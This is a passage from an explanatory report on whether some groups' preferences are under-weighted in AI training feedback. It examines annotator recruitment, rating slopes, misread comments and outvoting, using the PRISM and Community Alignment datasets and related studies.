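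The sign estimator is the easiest of these to try for a developer who already has anonymous choices, because it changes only the training loss. It would be a poor choice for a question like the one about college grants, where a few users have far more at stake than the rest. Groupwise learning suits that question better, provided the chatbot has information on which students come from low-income families.

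## Are some groups' preferences systematically under-weighted?

Some groups almost certainly have too little influence on AI training data, mainly because few of their members are annotators. There is much weaker evidence that any group loses influence because its members give milder ratings or use milder language.

Here, a group counts as under-weighted if its share of influence is smaller than its share of the chatbot's users. This is the one-person-one-vote standard, which is easier to apply to groups than average utility.

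### Four routes to low weight

A group can end up with little weight because developers recruit too few of its members, because its members express the same opinions less strongly, because a reader misjudges their words, or because a majority with different tastes outvotes them. Each route would leave different evidence:

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Would asking only for choices between answers prevent it? |
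|---|---|---|
| Too few annotators | The group supplies a smaller share of judgements than of users | No |
| Weaker voiced strength | Members feel as strongly as other people about the same answers but rate them closer together | Yes |
| Misread wording | A person or model scores members' comments as milder than they meant | Yes |
| Outvoting | The group's favourite answers lose even when its numbers, slopes and scores are right | No |

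A group can be outvoted without being under-weighted. If it makes up 20% of users and casts 20% of the votes, it has its full weight, even if it loses every time. Judged by average utility, its complaint is stronger if it has more at stake than the majority, like the students who needed to hear about college grants.

### How much each route can cost

Suppose a developer averages ratings from 100 annotators who all rate the same answers. Twenty belong to one group and have a slope of 0.8, and the other 80 have a slope of 1:

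group's share of influence = (20 × 0.8) ÷ (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 1) = 16.7%

Mild ratings have reduced the group's influence by 3.3 percentage points. If the developer had instead recruited only ten of its members and 90 other people, all with a slope of 1, the group would have 10% of the influence. Halving its numbers would therefore reduce its influence by three times as much.

The last column of this table shows how that affects a decision between two answers, assuming everyone feels equally strongly and the whole group prefers answer A.

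| Group's share of annotators | Group's slope | Share of influence | Share of the other annotators who must also prefer A for it to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 16.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 44.4% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 45.6% |

Mild ratings would hurt the group as much as halving its numbers only if its slope were about 0.44. At that slope, the gap between its members' ratings of good and bad answers would be less than half as large as everyone else's.

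A group that uses milder words loses even more influence if its comments are misread. Suppose the developer collects written comments and scores them with a language model that detects only 80% of the difference that the group's mild words convey. The group's effective slope falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and its influence falls to 13.8%. If annotators only chose between answers, the group would keep its 20% influence, as long as its members chose as consistently as everyone else.

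### Who the annotators are

Some early datasets relied on very few people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback for one influential Anthropic dataset. But Western countries did not always dominate. Among the OpenAI annotators who gave their details for another project, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States.

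Newer datasets cover more people. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, the source of the ratings that Raj calibrated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | Born in 75 countries, living in 38 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
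| What they do | Score each answer on a slider | Pick the best of four answers |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |

PRISM is still mostly Western. About 42% of its participants were born in the United States or Britain, 65% are white and 59% are native speakers of English. Only 60 people, or 4%, were born in Asia outside the Middle East. They include nine each from Japan, South Korea and India and four from China, but nobody in the dataset lived in India or China.

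More than half the world's people live in that part of Asia. Mild ratings alone could cut a group's influence from half to 4% only if its slope were about 0.04, which would mean its members gave superb and terrible answers almost the same score. Kirk and colleagues did not try to match the world's population, and they describe PRISM as biased towards English-speaking online workers. But if a developer trained a chatbot for the whole world on PRISM alone, Asian preferences would lose far more influence because of who was recruited than because of any plausible difference in how people rate.

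Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the choice of annotators matters. They repeatedly drew small panels from samples that roughly matched the US and British populations, let each panel pick the chatbot with its highest average rating, and measured how well that chatbot suited everyone. All-male panels tended to pick chatbots that suited other people less well. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people did well for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. This is direct evidence for the first route, although the study tested choosing between finished chatbots, not training a new one.

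Community Alignment has no scores to compare by country, because its annotators only pick a favourite. But they explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and researchers could use these explanations to check whether the strength of people's language for similar choices differs among the five countries.

PRISM links each score to the annotator's country. Kirk and colleagues compared regions by ranking chatbots on how often each outscored the others. One chatbot ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Ranking removes each person's offset, but differences in slope can still matter because the researchers treated scores within five points of each other as ties. If a rater with a slope of 1 scores two chatbots six points apart, the higher one wins, but a rater with the same preference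 and a slope of 0.8 scores them 4.8 points apart, which counts as a tie.

### Do region, age or politics predict how people rate?

Raj tested whether six traits predicted the offsets and slopes of PRISM's annotators: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only gender passed a strict correction for multiple tests, and it explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, that implies a gap of about three points out of 100 between their average offsets. (It isn't clear how Raj measured political orientation, which Kirk and colleagues do not list among their survey questions.)

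If the genders differ only in their offsets, neither loses influence when the same people rate both answers. A difference in slopes would reduce a group's influence, but none of the six traits predicted slopes. This is evidence against the idea that whole groups have less influence because they rate mildly.

It is weak evidence about region, however. Almost everyone in PRISM wrote in English and used a slider with the same English labels, from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In surveys, translated labels and the questionnaire's language explain part of the difference between countries, so PRISM's reliance on English may have removed some of the difference that Raj was looking for. The test of fluency was limited because only 49 of the 1,500 participants described their English as basic or intermediate.

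All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Regular users of such a site may rate more similarly than the general populations of their countries do.

The regions were also broad. Israelis made up 94% of participants from the Middle East, and South Africans more than three-quarters of those from Africa. "Asia" combined Japan and India, whose response styles differed greatly in Harzing's 26-country survey, so a regional average could cancel out differences between countries.

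Small numbers make such differences harder to detect. If Raj used PRISM's nine main regions and corrected for 12 tests (two for each trait, one with offsets and one with slopes), a rough calculation suggests that Raj would have missed a true gap of half a standard deviation between the slopes of the 60 people born in Asia and everyone else's more often than not. That would be a large gap, about as big as those between countries in the surveys where countries differ most.

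The slope itself is also an imperfect measure of expression. Raj measured it against the scores of one reward model trained on everybody's choices, so

slope = correlation between the person's ratings and the model's scores × (spread of ratings ÷ spread of scores)

If two people spread their ratings equally widely, but one's ratings correlate with the model's scores at 0.6 and the other's at 0.3, the second person's slope is half as large. A group with unusual tastes can therefore look mild when its members simply disagree with the model. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to real differences in what people value. A group that felt more strongly than others but expressed itself more mildly could also end up with an average slope, which would hide both differences.

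### When readers misjudge the words

People can use the same word to mean different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM participants said they would give an AI system. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter of the answers. But some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views.

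Readers disagreed about what participants meant. When two people independently labeled the values in a tenth of the answers, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the main human reader about as well, at 0.51 across the whole dataset, although that reader had seen the model's labels before finishing.

The instructions that annotators receive can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the ambiguity.

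These findings show that misreading is possible, but they are more about what people value than how strongly they feel. The tests of Persian politeness and of dissatisfaction in several languages are more relevant, since they suggest that models miss cues that differ between languages. Showing that a group is under-weighted in this way would require asking its members how strongly they meant their comments, then comparing their answers with a model's scores.

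### Losing to a majority

Outvoting affects anyone with minority tastes, whether or not they belong to a recognised group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so the chatbot learns to be direct. Someone who prefers caveats may also be in the minority on formality and on detail. If all three splits were 60 to 40 and independent, only about 22% of people would side with the majority on all three.

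A group's preferences can also be missed if none of the answers annotators can choose from suits it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot writes only secular replies, annotators who would prefer a religious one cannot show it.

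Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values, then compared their choices with answers written by 21 language models. By the researchers' measure, the models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to a question separately, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised that rate to 60%. The Community Alignment dataset uses this method, so it gives people with traditional values more chances to register a preference.

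Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied what happens when developers keep only the most popular answer. They had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to questions based on local online discussions. For each question, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more judges, so keeping only one would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. For instance, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

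The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won majority approval for about 80% of the questions. The figure therefore can't show that the discarded answers reflect shared cultural views, although participants' written reasons suggest that some of them do. Ordinary training may also lose less than this method, which keeps only one winner, because a reward model scores every answer and can score a runner-up almost as high as the winner. The study is relevant to whether some groups are outvoted, but it provides little evidence about how strongly people voice approval or disapproval, since participants could only accept or reject an answer.

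One method deliberately reduces the weight of some minority judgements. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They start with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and use it to set the weight of each choice made by people in the country:

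weight = e^((global score of chosen answer − global score of rejected answer) ÷ β), up to a maximum of 1

With β set to 1, a choice that agrees with the global model has a weight of 1. The weight is 0.37 if the global model scores the chosen answer 1 point lower than the rejected one, and 0.05 if the gap is 3 points.

Oh and colleagues give two main reasons. They argue that a small disagreement is likely to reflect a subtle but real cultural preference, whereas a large one is more likely to be an error. They also want to stop a country's model from learning extreme or harmful views in the name of representing its culture. They do not assume that the global model is right, and the weights do not depend on whether an answer is harmful.

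The second reason is easier to defend than the first. A strong cultural difference would also produce large disagreements, and the formula can't tell it from a mistake. This table shows the average results across the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models:

| Training on a country's choices | Accuracy on all its choices | Accuracy on choices that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
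| Equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Lower weights for large disagreements | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only choices that contradict the global model, with equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only choices that contradict the global model, with lower weights for large disagreements | 62.7% | 40.6% |

On its own, the weighting made the model worse at predicting the choices that set a country apart. It worked better when the researchers first removed the choices on which the country and the global model agreed. With the larger reward model, weighting alone raised overall accuracy from 62.9% to 63.0%. The method gives a minority less influence over its own country's model on the questions where it disagrees most with everyone else. The weights depend on how far choices depart from the global model, not on how emphatically annotators rated the answers, so this too concerns minorities being outvoted.

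### Are the recorded preferences stable?

A group could also lose influence over pooled choices if its members answered less consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues checked how stable people's ratings are by finding cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, 36% did. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange, a user and a chatbot saying hello, scores of 10, 50 and 100.

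Demographic traits, political views and personality explained little or none of the inconsistency in annotators' answers in PluriHarms. This is some evidence that inconsistent answers don't cause certain groups' preferences to be under-weighted, although the study had only 100 annotators and could have missed small differences.

Removing inconsistent annotators might create a new imbalance. People who were more consistent than average rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the rating gap may come from the limits of the scale, since someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who used this filter could remove the more permissive annotators along with the careless ones.

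### Does mild expression cost groups influence?

The best argument that some groups' preferences are systematically under-weighted is that each step leading to it is plausible. Cultural groups differ in how they use rating scales, averaged ratings and strength labels turn those differences into unequal influence, and a model may take understatement in written comments literally. The influence a group lost this way would add to what it loses through recruitment.

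The argument against systematic under-weighting is that the differences between groups are probably too small to matter much. In the study with 30 fictional people, Japanese students chose an end point for 59% of their non-neutral answers and Americans did so for 67%. End points are two steps from the middle of that scale and other non-neutral answers are one step away, so non-neutral answers averaged 1.59 steps from the middle for the Japanese students and 1.67 for the Americans. If the ratio of these averages, 0.95, were also the ratio of the groups' slopes, a group with 20% of the annotators would still have 19.2% of the influence. Even the ratio between the least and most extreme samples, Hong Kong and Changchun, would leave it with about 18%. These estimates leave out differences in how often people chose the neutral answer. Many developers also ask annotators only for choices, which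 removes differences in slope altogether.

The second argument is stronger for ratings, where it rests on measured differences, than for written comments, where nobody has measured how much influence a group loses. Individuals differ much more than groups do, so a person who rates everything mildly can lose a lot of influence even if no group does.

None of these studies directly tests whether mild expression reduces a group's influence on a reward model. Raj's analysis comes closest, but it tests for groups with unusual slopes and doesn't measure what a model learns from them. Researchers could test this fairly easily with PRISM by training one reward model on its ratings and another on the choices those ratings imply, using the same people and answers. If mild ratings reduce a group's influence, switching from ratings to choices should improve predictions of that group's preferences more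 than predictions of other people's.
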